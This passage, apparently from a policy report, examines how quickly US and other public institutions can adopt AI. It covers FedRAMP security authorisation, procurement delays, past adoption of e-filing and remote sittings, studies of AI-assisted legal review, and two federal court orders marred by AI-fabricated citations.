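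Agencies can avoid the wait by taking money from something else, and many probably do for a few hundred chatbot subscriptions. But some senior officials interested in AI had no money they could divert from more urgent work. The Technology Modernization Fund pays for projects outside the normal budget cycle and has put $51 million into AI-related ones. Applicants must produce detailed plans covering several years and usually have to repay the money.

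How long a tender takes depends mostly on whether a suitable contract already exists. EU rules normally give bidders at least 30 days to submit an electronic bid in an open tender, and the buyer must then wait ten days before signing. Writing the specification and comparing the bids usually takes longer than either of these periods.

A badly written specification can cause an even longer delay, because the institution may have to start again. IPU's *Innovation Tracker Issue 26* reports from an April 2026 webinar on procurement that Pacific parliaments leave technical staff out when they write specifications, assess suppliers and evaluate bids. Administrators without a technical background have often made the main decisions before anyone consults those staff. Participants proposed that technical staff sign off every specification, which would take little time compared with a second tender.

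Most of these parliaments' procurement rules also define a "local" supplier as one registered in the country. In a small island state, that leaves almost no qualified bidders for specialist digital work and rules out regional companies with experience of the Pacific. The webinar produced no figures for the time lost.

In 2025 the General Services Administration took over much of the negotiating for US agencies through its OneGov programme, which agrees prices with suppliers so that each agency doesn't have to. Under the first ChatGPT deal, in August 2025, an agency paid $1 for a year. That removed nearly all the cost and much of the tendering, but ChatGPT did not get mid-level security authorisation until April 2026. For agencies that required that authorisation, security was a bigger obstacle than price during those eight months.

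OpenAI has since changed its terms, and now charges agencies no platform fee and takes 50% off eligible usage. An office whose staff ask a chatbot occasional questions would pay little. An inspector general who wanted to run millions of pages of invoices through a model could face a large, hard-to-predict bill, and might have to seek the money through the normal budget cycle.

### FedRAMP and its faster successor

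Before a US executive agency puts its data in a company's cloud service, the service normally has to pass a security assessment under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The programme sets common standards so that agencies can share one assessment instead of each testing the same service. It has three main levels, Low, Moderate and High, based on how much harm a breach could do. In 2026 FedRAMP renamed them Classes B, C and D. Congress and the courts make their own security decisions.

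On the old route, a company first had to find an agency willing to sponsor it. It then documented its security measures at length, paid an independent assessor to test them, and sent the results to the agency and FedRAMP for review. FedRAMP (2025) described itself as "a program operating in crisis" in late 2024. Final authorisation took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Almost 90 services were waiting, and FedRAMP planned to complete only 50 that year.

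FedRAMP cleared the backlog by moving nearly all its staff onto it and narrowing the final review. Reviewers now check that agencies have the information they need to judge risks, instead of trying to eliminate every risk themselves. FedRAMP completed 131 authorisations through the old route in the year to September 2025 and cut the final review to under 30 days. The 30-day figure covers only the last stage, so comparing it with the earlier two to three years would exaggerate the improvement.

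The larger reform is FedRAMP 20x, which the government announced in March 2025. Under it, a company no longer needs a sponsor and shows that its service is secure mainly through automated tests instead of long documents.

The first pilot, for the Low level, opened at the end of May 2025 and produced its first authorisations in late July. Demand was higher than FedRAMP had expected, and its *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that it finished reviewing only 13 of 26 complete applications during the pilot. A government shutdown added to the delay by stopping FedRAMP from meeting companies for six weeks. The Moderate pilot began on 18 November 2025 and led to its first authorisations on 6 March 2026, less than four months later (FedRAMP, 2026). These times probably make the new route look faster than it is, because the Moderate pilot admitted only companies that had passed the first pilot, AI services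 with priority and a few other essential tools.

FedRAMP had hoped to open the Low and Moderate routes to every company by the end of March 2026, but they opened on 31 August, according to FedRAMP (2026). The AI search company Perplexity received the first full certification at the Moderate level on 29 October, according to the compliance company Secureframe. That was less than two months after the route opened, though Perplexity had presumably prepared in advance.

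ChatGPT is the best example of how long the new route takes a large AI supplier. In August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritising chatbots that federal workers would use routinely. To qualify, a company had to keep each customer's data separate and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months (FedRAMP, 2025). ChatGPT joined the priority list on 2 September 2025 (FedRAMP changelog), and OpenAI (2026) announced its Moderate authorisation almost eight months later, on 27 April 2026. That is much shorter than two to three years, but OpenAI had plenty of money and extra help from FedRAMP, and may have started preparing before September.

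The fast lane favours tools that large departments want, because a company has to show demand from at least five of the biggest agencies or get a recommendation from the council of agencies' chief information officers. A company selling a chatbot for general office work can easily meet that condition. It would be harder for one selling a specialised tool for auditors or ethics officials, and such a tool might not count as a chatbot for routine use.

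Bodies with more sensitive data wait longer. FedRAMP planned to pilot 20x at the High level in late 2026 and offer it formally in early 2027. Until then, a supplier that needs High authorisation has to use the old route. That route will stop issuing new certifications on 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's timetable. Classified information needs a further approval. Microsoft got approval for its version of OpenAI's models to handle secret and top secret data in early 2025, about half a year after FedRAMP High (Microsoft, 2025). Anyone investigating an intelligence agency would need tools with that kind of approval.

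After FedRAMP authorises a product, each agency still has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. It can reuse the evidence from the FedRAMP review, but its own officials must sign off on the decision.

### How old are models when agencies can use them?

The authorisation dates in this table come from four announcements: Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service within the FedRAMP High* (2024), AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025), AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), and OpenAI's from April 2026. AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and Bedrock is its service for running other companies' models.

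| Model | Public release | Authorised for US agencies | Gap | Product and level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | August 2024 | 3 months | Azure OpenAI, High |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | May 2025 | 11 months | Bedrock, High |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | June 2026 | Under 4 months | Bedrock, High |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | April 2026 | Under 1 month | ChatGPT Enterprise, Moderate |

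The gap seems to be shrinking, but four models are too few to be sure. The two Bedrock rows make the fairest comparison because they cover the same product at the same level. In those rows, the gap fell from 11 months to under four.

The GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 rows show short waits partly by luck, because in both cases the whole product was authorised shortly after a new model came out. Counting from ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service took 20 months to get this authorisation for its government cloud, and ChatGPT Enterprise took 41 months. An agency that insisted on using ChatGPT itself at the Moderate level therefore waited nearly three and a half years, although the model it then received was only a few days old.

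A clearer trend is that AWS is putting Anthropic's models in GovCloud, its separate cloud for the US government and regulated industries, sooner after their release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet arrived there on 31 October 2024, four months after its release, according to AWS's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku models are now available* (2024). Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025 and reached GovCloud that November, as AWSInsider's *AWS Expands Reach of Latest Claude Sonnet 'Most Intelligent' AI Model* (2025) reported. Claude Fable 5.1 reached GovCloud on 1 September 2026, the same day AWS offered it to everyone else, according to AWS (2026).

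However, a model can be available in GovCloud without being authorised. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was available there for almost seven months before AWS announced that it had FedRAMP High approval. In May 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models* listed no authorised Claude model newer than the 4.5 generation, which dated from the previous autumn. In June, AWS's newsletter described GPT-5.4 as authorised but Claude Opus 4.8 only as available. Security reviews may not fully explain these delays, because by April 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute partly about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

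Open-weight models have not reached agencies any sooner through these cloud services. AWS announced approval of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3 together, 13 months after Llama 3 came out in April 2024. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS was almost 11 months old when AWS announced its approval alongside the much newer GPT-5.4. An agency could avoid FedRAMP by downloading an open model and running it on its own machines, but it would still need its own security approval.

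### What an upgrade has to repeat

Until recently, adding a model to an approved AI service took almost as much paperwork as a major redesign. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* describes the old procedure, in which the supplier wrote a change request and an outside assessor drew up a test plan. The agency had to approve both before the supplier could make the change. The assessor then tested the result, and the agency decided whether to accept it or have the supplier fix the problems.

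The Business Software Alliance, a lobby group for software companies, said in December 2023 that such requests took 4 to 12 months. Its members had an interest in making the process look slow. But FedRAMP acknowledged that a few overburdened agency security teams were holding up new technology across the government.

Since February 2026, suppliers on the old route have had the option of notifying agencies of changes instead of asking permission, according to FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026). The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), let a company add a model to an approved service and then tell its customers within 10 business days of finishing, provided no federal data goes to a new service. The rules become compulsory in January 2027, with a longer transition for services on the old route.

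A supplier has to give more notice before adding an AI capability that handles federal data differently. FedRAMP's examples are bringing in another company's service and training a model on federal data. The supplier has to announce its plans at least 30 business days ahead, or about six weeks, and confirm them at least 10 business days ahead. The rule would probably also cover an AI agent that could read and change records in several systems, so moving from a chatbot to an agent may take longer than moving to a better chatbot. Six weeks is still a small delay compared with the old process.

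According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the government version does not initially include every commercial feature, so an agency may have the newest model but lack some of the tools that make it useful.

### Legal review, old systems and skills

New models can come with new data terms, which lawyers then have to review. Anthropic classes Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model", so extra policies on data retention, safety review and access apply wherever it is sold. AWS and Anthropic have built safeguards intended to let eligible customers use such models while keeping their data in a cloud environment the customers control. An audit office that had approved an earlier Claude model would still need to check whether it was eligible for these safeguards before its staff gave Fable 5.1 confidential files.

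Agencies have incomplete guidance for these reviews. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the White House's AI guidance does not fully cover privacy risks, according to Brookings. Each agency has to work out the rest alone or wait for more guidance.

Another law slows down tools that need feedback from the public. Before running some kinds of survey, an agency has to invite public comment and get approval from the White House budget office, a process that can take six to nine months. This could delay a benefits agency that wants to ask claimants whether its AI system's explanations make sense, and each new survey may need approval. The law doesn't affect a chatbot that only staff use.

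Old computer systems are an obstacle only for AI tools that need to connect to them. In the UK, an estimated 28% of central government systems were out of date in 2024, according to a March 2025 report by the Public Accounts Committee. A civil servant can paste a report into a chatbot whatever the state of those systems. But an AI system that looks for fraud in payments needs regular access to payment records, which may be in several databases with different formats. Oversight often needs tools with this kind of access, so old systems probably delay it more than they delay everyday office use. Most of the connecting work is done once, since a newer model can use the same cleaned-up data.

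Governments also lack people who can do this work. The same committee reported that about half of the posts in the UK civil service's digital and data recruitment campaigns went unfilled in 2024. In the US, Brookings found that just under 3% of more than 56,000 technical job listings posted by the federal government since 2016 mentioned AI skills. The share had reached about 8% by 2024, after President Biden ordered a hiring drive. Since the start of 2025, agencies have listed only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise. Workforce cuts may also have removed recent recruits first, because employees on probation are easier to dismiss.

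Agencies can buy AI subscriptions without having AI engineers, so the shortage of engineers matters most when a trial has to become a working system. Contractors were involved in 72% of the AI uses that US agencies had fully deployed, and agencies developed the rest entirely by themselves. Among projects not yet deployed, the split was roughly even. Agencies may be able to build a prototype but need a contractor to finish it, or they may be doing more of their newer projects in-house. The data fit both explanations, and more than half of the listed uses had no details about who developed them.

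Relying on contractors can save an agency the months it would take to recruit staff. But it adds to the problem Vaintrob raised, of officials who lack the expertise to check what suppliers tell them.

Training takes less time than hiring, but staff need further training as models improve. The General Services Administration runs AI courses for federal employees, but Brookings found that employees had few incentives to take part given their other work. A short update with each major model release would probably help more than one long course before the first release.

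### Are the delays worth it?

The main argument for slow approval is that governments hold data people can't choose to withhold, such as tax returns, medical records and witnesses' names. A leak could endanger an informant. It could also discourage people from reporting misconduct, which would weaken an institution that had adopted AI to investigate it. Public money is another reason for care, because a department that signs a long contract for a poor tool may be unable to afford a good one a year later.

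Brookings also points to public failures in the Netherlands and Australia. Dutch tax officials, using a system that included automated risk scores, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, and the scandal helped bring down the government in 2021. Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated income averaging to demand repayments from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing.

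Both cases support careful legal review much more than long security checks. The Australian system's method was unlawful, so it could have passed every test of encryption and access control and still done harm. Government lawyers had warned before it began that it might be illegal. The failure was ignoring their review, and a longer one might have made no difference.

FedRAMP similarly checks whether a cloud service protects data, and provides little evidence about whether the model's answers are accurate or fair. Brookings notes that Elon Musk's company xAI has sought FedRAMP High authorisation despite a history of updating its models to reflect Musk's political preferences. An auditor would need to test such a model separately, for example by checking whether it finds faults equally well in projects run by the government's friends and its critics.

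Delay is therefore most justified when an institution first lets a supplier hold its data, and again when a new capability changes where the data goes. There is little reason to repeat a full security review because a supplier has put a better model on the same servers. FedRAMP's new rules roughly follow this division, and they save time on upgrades while appearing to weaken confidentiality very little. They put more trust in suppliers, who decide which kind of change they are making. FedRAMP can ask for the records behind that decision, and it can require a supplier under a formal plan to correct problems to get approval in advance.

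Approval also gives the executive some power over the tools its watchdogs use. FedRAMP's director reports to an official who, from February 2026, was also the federal chief information officer in the White House budget office. An executive order could also exclude models with "ideological biases or social agendas" from federal contracts. Delaying or excluding a model could therefore affect inspectors general as much as the officials they are investigating.

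## How fast did these institutions adopt earlier technology, in normal times and in emergencies?

US federal trial courts took almost ten years after their first internet filing to set up electronic filing systems nearly everywhere. In March 2020, Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of its Congress, held its first online vote eight days after changing its rules to allow one. An institution that is slow to adopt AI might be able to speed up in the same way if somebody tried to seize power, depending on what made adoption so quick in 2020.

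### Ten years for electronic filing

Federal courts began experimenting with electronic filing in 1988. On 3 January 1996, a Detroit law firm electronically filed a complaint in a maritime asbestos case at the federal court in Cleveland, according to *Electronic Filing Comes to State and Federal Courts* (Apple, 1996). The court received tens of thousands of asbestos cases a year, each with about 100 parties, so it badly needed an alternative to paper.

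The dates below come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Case Management/Electronic Case Files* (2005), the U.S. Courts' *Case Management/Electronic Case Files (CM/ECF)* (2008) and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *Supreme Court Electronic Filing System* (2017).

| Date | Step | Years since first filing (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 14 pilot courts | 4 |
| Early 2001 | National roll-out starts in bankruptcy courts | 5 |
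| May 2002 | National roll-out starts in district courts | 6 |
| November 2005 | System running in 175 of about 188 district and bankruptcy courts | 10 |
| June 2008 | System running in 99% of federal courts | 12 |
| November 2017 | Supreme Court starts its own system, with paper still the official form | 22 |

Each court needed only about ten months to put the system in place. It took most of the ten years to test the system in different kinds of court, add features until it could replace the courts' old systems, and then roll it out in stages. Even the pioneering court in Cleveland extended it gradually, opening it to lawyers for asbestos cases in January 1996, civil cases in October 1997 and criminal cases only in March 2004, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. Los Angeles is also starting mainly with civil cases as it tests its AI clerk.

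In 1995 it was unclear which digital signature standard would win, so the developers let lawyers sign with a login and password as a temporary shortcut. Courts were still using passwords seventeen years later. Greenwood and Bockweg (2012), in *Insights to Building a Successful E-Filing Case Management Service*, report no case of a lawyer denying a filing or of anyone illegally tampering with a document. Both had managed the project, so they had a reason to present it favourably.

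Courts that already had electronic filing coped better with emergencies. The attacks of 11 September 2001 put New York's federal bankruptcy courthouse, a few blocks from the World Trade Center, out of use for several weeks, but the court's electronic system kept running while staff worked elsewhere. In October 2005, when a stricter bankruptcy law took effect, courts received 603,000 new cases, compared with about 125,000 in a normal month. Lawyers opened 463,000 of them online, leaving court staff to open 140,000, not many more than a normal month's total. A court facing a flood of AI-written filings would also benefit from having its tools in place beforehand.

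### Cloud services in parliaments

Parliaments have also been slow to rent storage and computing power from cloud services instead of running everything on their own machines. IPU compares cloud use in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 editions of its World e-Parliament series, and Rey gives the figure from the 2026 edition.

| Edition | What the figure covers | Share of parliaments |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Cloud storage | 12% |
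| 2020 | Cloud storage | 39% |
| 2024 | Any cloud service | 68% |
| 2026 | Cloud services | 83% |

The share of parliaments using the cloud rose by about seven percentage points a year throughout, though the broader definition may explain part of the increase after 2020. If growth was steady between the surveys, half of parliaments were using the cloud by about 2022, some 16 years after Amazon launched its cloud storage service. Many used it only for less important systems. In 2024 the IPU found that many parliaments still preferred to keep databases and document management on their own machines.

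Parliaments' reported use of AI has grown much faster than their use of cloud services, but a lot of that AI use is probably informal. A parliament can't move its databases to the cloud informally, so cloud adoption is a better guide to how long official deployment takes.

### Remote sittings in spring 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic made courts and parliaments move much faster. The table shows how long two courts and two parliaments took to sit remotely.

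| Institution | Counting from | First remote sitting | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Supreme Court | Lockdown announced, 23 March | 24 March | 1 |
| Brazil's Chamber of Deputies | Rules changed, 17 March | 25 March | 8 |
| UK House of Commons | MPs left early for Easter, 25 March | 22 April | 28 |
| US Supreme Court | Building closed to the public, 12 March | 4 May | 53 |

The rows have different starting points, so small differences between them mean little. The House of Commons was on a planned holiday for most of its 28 days.

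Brazil's Chamber of Deputies needed a system that let 513 members debate and vote, which had to be more than a simple videoconference, according to the Chamber's *Virtual Plenary Strategy and Architecture*. DemocracySpot's *Virtual Parliaments in Times of Coronavirus* (2020) reports that members spoke through an outside company's video service but registered their attendance and voted through systems that the Chamber's staff had built and ran. By 9 April 2020, the Chamber had held ten virtual sessions and dealt with 15 pieces of legislation. It voted on 59 bills between April and June, up from 32 in the same months of 2019, according to The Brazilian Report (2020).

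These figures show that the Chamber could pass laws remotely, but they are little evidence of how well it scrutinised them. Its permanent committees, which normally examine bills before the full house votes, did not operate in 2020. Remote sittings could also help the president. The Brazilian Senate began work on its own remote system on 13 March, according to its *Technology Transfer Handbook*, and first used it a week later to approve President Jair Bolsonaro's request to recognise a state of emergency. This recognition suspended some deadlines in Brazil's fiscal responsibility law, according to Licks Legal's *How Covid-19 Is Affecting The Brazilian Government*.

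The Chamber reversed some of these changes when it amended its rules in 2021. Committees met in person again but held public hearings online, and members kept using the voting app as well as the panels in the chamber (Brazil's Chamber of Deputies' *Resolução nº 14, de 2020* (2020)).

During the Covid-19 pandemic, up to 120 UK MPs could join House of Commons debates by video while 50 sat in the chamber. They first voted remotely on 12 May 2020. By 2 June the government, which controls most of the Commons' timetable, had let remote voting lapse and won a vote to make MPs vote in person. Parliament kept more of the changes that voters don't see. Hansard Society's *How the Covid-19 pandemic has accelerated parliamentary modernisation* predicts that much of the innovation in internal systems will last, and reports that one member of the House of Lords called virtual committee work a revelation.

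The US Supreme Court heard ten arguments by telephone in May 2020 and moved the other postponed cases to the autumn. The justices asked questions in order of seniority instead of interrupting freely. They returned to the courtroom in October 2021 but kept the live audio broadcasts that began with the telephone hearings. The switch to remote hearings was easier for the UK Supreme Court because it was already streaming its hearings online.

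Supreme courts rarely hear witnesses and have no juries, so they can go remote more easily than trial courts. US federal trial judges could hold many criminal hearings by video or telephone only after Congress passed a law on 27 March 2020. Defendants had to consent, and judges could take a guilty plea or pass sentence this way only if waiting would seriously harm the interests of justice. The power expired in May 2023.

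Most parliaments adopted remote sittings later than Brazil's, which Inter-Parliamentary Union (2021) lists as an early adopter, along with Spain's and Chile's. The *World e-Parliament Report 2022* (Inter-Parliamentary Union, 2022) gives the share of parliaments that had met remotely by each of three dates.

| By | Full sittings | Committee meetings | Parliaments surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 17% | 47% | 64 |
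| End of 2020 | 33% | 65% | 116 |
| 2022 | 51% | 77% | 123 |

The first survey was much smaller than the others, so part of the growth may come from which parliaments answered. *Virtual Members* puts the share with remote full sittings even lower, at about one in ten three months into the emergency. Some parliaments didn't need remote sittings. Iceland's, for example, spread its members across neighbouring rooms. But despite an obvious emergency and familiar tools, 14% of parliaments were not sitting at all between March and June 2020, and 36% were holding reduced meetings.

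### Would a power grab allow the same speed?

Institutions adopted video tools quickly in 2020 because the tools were mature, many people already had them at home, meeting in person was dangerous or forbidden, and leaders mostly agreed that work had to continue. Probably few of these conditions would hold during a power grab.

Video calls were an old technology, and some parliaments already did official work remotely before the pandemic. New Zealand's committees had taken evidence by video, and Spain's lower house let absent members vote online. In 2020, these parliaments mainly expanded what they already did. In a crisis, an audit office that already used AI every week could do the same, while one with no approved tool would have to adopt its first. Practice in one emergency can also help in a very different one. Ukraine's parliament told the Inter-Parliamentary Union that its experience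 of the pandemic had been extremely useful in wartime.

AI comes closest to meeting the condition of access at home, at least for work on public documents. To work on confidential evidence, staff need an approved tool and a supplier that will keep serving them. They can't count on that supplier if it is helping with the power grab or depends on the government for contracts.

Lack of equipment was a serious problem for some parliaments in 2020. Burundi's parliament had no equipment for remote work and passed several laws late. But money doesn't seem to have been decisive overall, since 64% of parliaments in low-income countries had used virtual methods by 2022, compared with 53% in high-income countries.

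During the pandemic, even judges who disliked video hearings often had to use them because they could not hold hearings any other way. A power grab may not force the same change, since the courthouse may well stay open and clerks can still read every document themselves, though too slowly to keep up. The danger may also be hard to recognise if it comes as a series of orders that each look lawful. By the time most judges or legislators agree that there is an emergency, they may have little time left to adopt anything.

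An open power grab can also happen too quickly for institutions to adopt new tools. When President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, members of the National Assembly got past soldiers and police and voted it down in person within three hours, using procedures they already knew.

Agreement among leaders is the condition a power grab is most likely to remove. In 2020, governments had a reason to help legislatures meet because they needed them to approve emergency spending and laws. A government trying to escape scrutiny has a reason to obstruct the institutions that check it, and it may control the money, networks or security approvals they need. The British government could end remote voting through an ordinary vote because it had a majority. Brazil's Chamber was better protected because it ran its own voting system and its rules let the Chamber's president decide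 when to return to in-person votes, after taking account of the health ministry's advice.

Legal obstacles are also harder to remove without agreement. *Virtual Members* reports that Spain, Brazil, Norway and Finland all amended their laws to allow remote sittings, while Estonia interpreted its existing laws more flexibly. Only 26% of Asian parliaments had held a virtual full sitting by 2022. The others most often had not because their constitutions or laws prevented it. The Inter-Parliamentary Union therefore recommends that parliaments review their legal frameworks before the next emergency. For AI, the equivalent would be deciding in advance which tools staff may use on which documents, and who can authorise further uses.

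### Rushed adoption and emergency teams

Institutions that adopt AI quickly in a crisis may do it badly. Vaintrob warns in *The AI Adoption Gap* that moving slowly now makes a rush later more likely, for example after a conspicuous government failure. Agencies would then have less time for testing, security and building their own tools. They might also have fewer companies to buy from and less bargaining power, and the systems they deploy might be more capable and therefore more dangerous when they fail. Vaintrob prefers gradual adoption, which gives staff time to learn and to test safeguards, but acknowledges that it could make officials complacent about the risks or too eager to automate.

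Before the pandemic, members of Spain's parliament who voted online got a phone call to confirm that the vote was theirs. In 2020, with so many members absent, the parliament replaced the call with a personal access code, according to *Continuity in Congress*. Dropping the call was probably a small risk, because members can look up their recorded votes and complain if one is wrong. Rushed use of AI could produce errors that are much harder to notice. If a model leaves the most damaging contract out of its summary of 50,000 documents, an investigator may never learn that the contract exists.

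Vaintrob expects agencies in a crisis to abandon safeguards they find too burdensome, and so recommends focusing on a few strong ones that are easy to follow. For an investigator, one such safeguard might be to search a random sample of the documents by hand before relying on the summary.

Vaintrob also proposes that people outside government prepare for a rush to adopt AI. AI experts would form standby teams that agencies could quickly bring in on secondment. Others would write protocols for fast but reasonably safe adoption, build tools that agencies could deploy at short notice, and keep testing the leading AI systems so that agencies buying in a hurry would have some evidence to use.

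The history of electronic filing gives some support to the LessWrong commenter's objection that tools prepared outside government would still take time to adopt. Each new court took about ten months to adopt a system that already worked, even with help from central staff and a mentor from an experienced court. But those courts were not in a crisis, and they were replacing their whole case management system. A team helping ten investigators search one set of documents would have a much smaller job.

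The objection is strongest against teams that an institution first meets during the emergency. An institution could sign the contract, vet the experts and approve the tools beforehand, then have its own staff practise with both on real work. Experts seconded to a ministry take instructions from it, so they could strengthen the power grab if the executive were behind it. Courts, legislatures and audit offices would need their own agreements with such teams, and funding that the executive could not withhold.

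## Does using AI make an institution a stronger check?

AI has made people better at some oversight tasks in tests, but it is less clear whether it does so inside working institutions. Most of the AI use described so far is clerical. The time it saves, as in the British office assistant trials, makes an institution a stronger check only if staff use it to do more checking. Better evidence comes from tests in which people or AI systems did the checking and researchers marked their answers.

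### Checking debt collectors' claims

Some companies buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over debts respond. When someone doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment, so the company wins without a contest and only the court can test its evidence. The court receives up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year, and the court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each, although the average file is 55 pages long.

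*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 188 requests that the court had granted. The court should have refused 4% of them outright, for example because the debt was too old, and awarded less money in 10%. It should have made the company correct errors first in 32%.

The researchers then built an AI assistant with help from the court's judges and attorneys. For each legal requirement, the assistant finds the relevant pages and has OpenAI's GPT-4.1 pick out quotes and tables. It discards any quote it can't find in the original file, then uses the rest to recommend whether the case meets the requirement. The user can see each quote highlighted in the file and makes the final decision.

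Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant by training 66 law students for 80 minutes and giving it to some of them, chosen at random. Both groups used the same checklist and had up to ten minutes per case.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements judged correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Average time per requirement | 49 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Claims the court should refuse, caught | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
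| Excessive claims, caught | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

The differences in the first two rows are very unlikely to be due to chance. The last two rows cover few cases, so one or two decisions could noticeably change the results. Much of the improvement in accuracy came from fewer false alarms, which reduces a court's work but doesn't stop more bad claims. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students got right.

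The unassisted students did surprisingly well compared with the court. The researchers sampled 92 requests before looking at the outcomes. The court had refused none of them, although six had defects that should have ruled out a judgment. The students had a checklist and more than twice as much time as the court's attorneys, so a court could gain a lot from a checklist and more staff, even without AI. The AI assistant would be most useful to a court that can't afford the staff.

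### Legal research and audits

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested four AI products and a group of lawyers on 200 legal research questions typical of private practice. The products scored within four points of each other and matched or beat the lawyers, according to LawSites' *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi, which makes one of the products, says its product scored 80% for accuracy, compared with 71% for the lawyers. ChatGPT, the general-purpose chatbot among the four, did about as well as the specialised legal tools.

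Public defenders in New Jersey had a worse experience. The state pays them to represent people who can't afford a lawyer, so much of their work involves challenging police and prosecutors. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. They found problems in 66% of the answers, including invented material, omissions and a failure to deal with legal nuance.

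These results don't necessarily conflict. NotebookLM had only a small set of briefs to work from, and counting every answer with any problem is a stricter measure than scoring accuracy. The lawyers in Vals AI's test were also far from perfect. But a public defender can't assume a tool that does well on questions from private practice will be as reliable in a criminal case.

Auditors can use AI to decide what to audit. *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy* (Ash, Galletta and Giommoni, 2025) describes a model trained to predict corruption in Brazilian municipalities from their budgets. The model combines many simple decision trees and is not a chatbot. In simulations with the same number of audits, choosing municipalities with the model caught almost twice as many corrupt ones as choosing at random.

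The gain from using a model to target audits could shrink in practice, because mayors who learned which budget patterns attract auditors could hide the money elsewhere. Random audits avoid this problem because every mayor faces the same risk of being audited. An audit office could therefore keep some audits random, which would also give it unbiased data for updating the model.

AI can also process findings that auditors have already made. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025) turns the text of Brazilian audit reports into an automated index of corruption, which tracks the counts researchers made by hand. A legislature or newspaper could use such an index to compare far more reports than its staff could read, but the index wouldn't reveal anything the auditors had missed.

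All of this evidence comes from tests, simulations and past records. None of it shows an institution stopping more abuses after it adopted AI than before. The investigations by ProPublica and others come closer, because reporters used language models to produce stories about powerful people, but there was no comparison group of reporters working without AI.

### Two flawed court orders

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal district judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in an investors' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers pointed out serious errors in it. According to a letter to Neals from Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee (Grassley 2025), the opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases, included quotes that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and attributed statements to the defendants that they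 said they had never made.

Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and that the judge's staff had then mistakenly published an early draft of the opinion before its usual checks. Neals withdrew the opinion after the errors were discovered. The judge had already banned generative AI in research and drafting, but only verbally. The ban is now in writing and applies until the federal courts adopt a formal policy.

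The intern had broken a ban, so the case is one of shadow use and is little evidence of how an approved tool would have performed. The missed checks mattered at least as much, because they should have caught invented quotes whether a person or a chatbot had produced them.

The incident could still delay official use of AI in Neals's chambers for a long time. In September 2026, the chair of the judiciary's AI task force expected more guidance within a year. If a formal policy takes that long, the written ban will have lasted almost two years.

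The error also put pressure on other judges. Senator Grassley urged every federal judge to develop formal measures against AI misuse, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. Such rules might reassure cautious judges, but waiting for them delays adoption. A separate attempt to write rules on AI in litigation has stalled so badly that officials may shelve it, Law360 reports in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

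The courts' interim guidance is less strict than Neals's ban. It allows experiments with AI but recommends extreme caution in using it on novel legal questions (Administrative Office of the US Courts, 2025). Challenges to a new government policy often raise such questions, so judges who follow this advice will probably be slowest to use AI in some of the cases that matter most for restraining the government.

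One person's misuse of AI can quickly lead to a rule for everybody. In November 2026, a lawyer in Illinois answered nearly all of a federal judge's questions by reading a chatbot's responses from a phone. The judge, Nancy Rosenstengel, then barred lawyers and people representing themselves from using AI to present arguments in court (Hürriyet Daily News, *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom*, 2026). The rule doesn't stop judges or their clerks from using AI.

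The second flawed order probably did more damage to a check on government. On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal district judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case and quoted four phrases that weren't in the law. It also cited declarations from four people who may not exist. Wingate said a clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity on an early draft, which the court had then published by mistake.

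Wingate replaced the order, but the new version still cited a case that doesn't exist, and the news outlet *Mississippi Today* questioned that citation the same month. In October 2026, an appeals court took Wingate off the case and cancelled a later order that had continued to block the law. The court called Wingate's orders "sloppy edicts", according to Law360's *'Grave Errors': 5th Circ. Boots Judge After AI 'Botch Job'*.

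The appeals court did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Fifteen months after the first order, the challengers had lost their protection and a new judge had to take up that question. AI may not be the only reason for this outcome, because the appeals court also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents.

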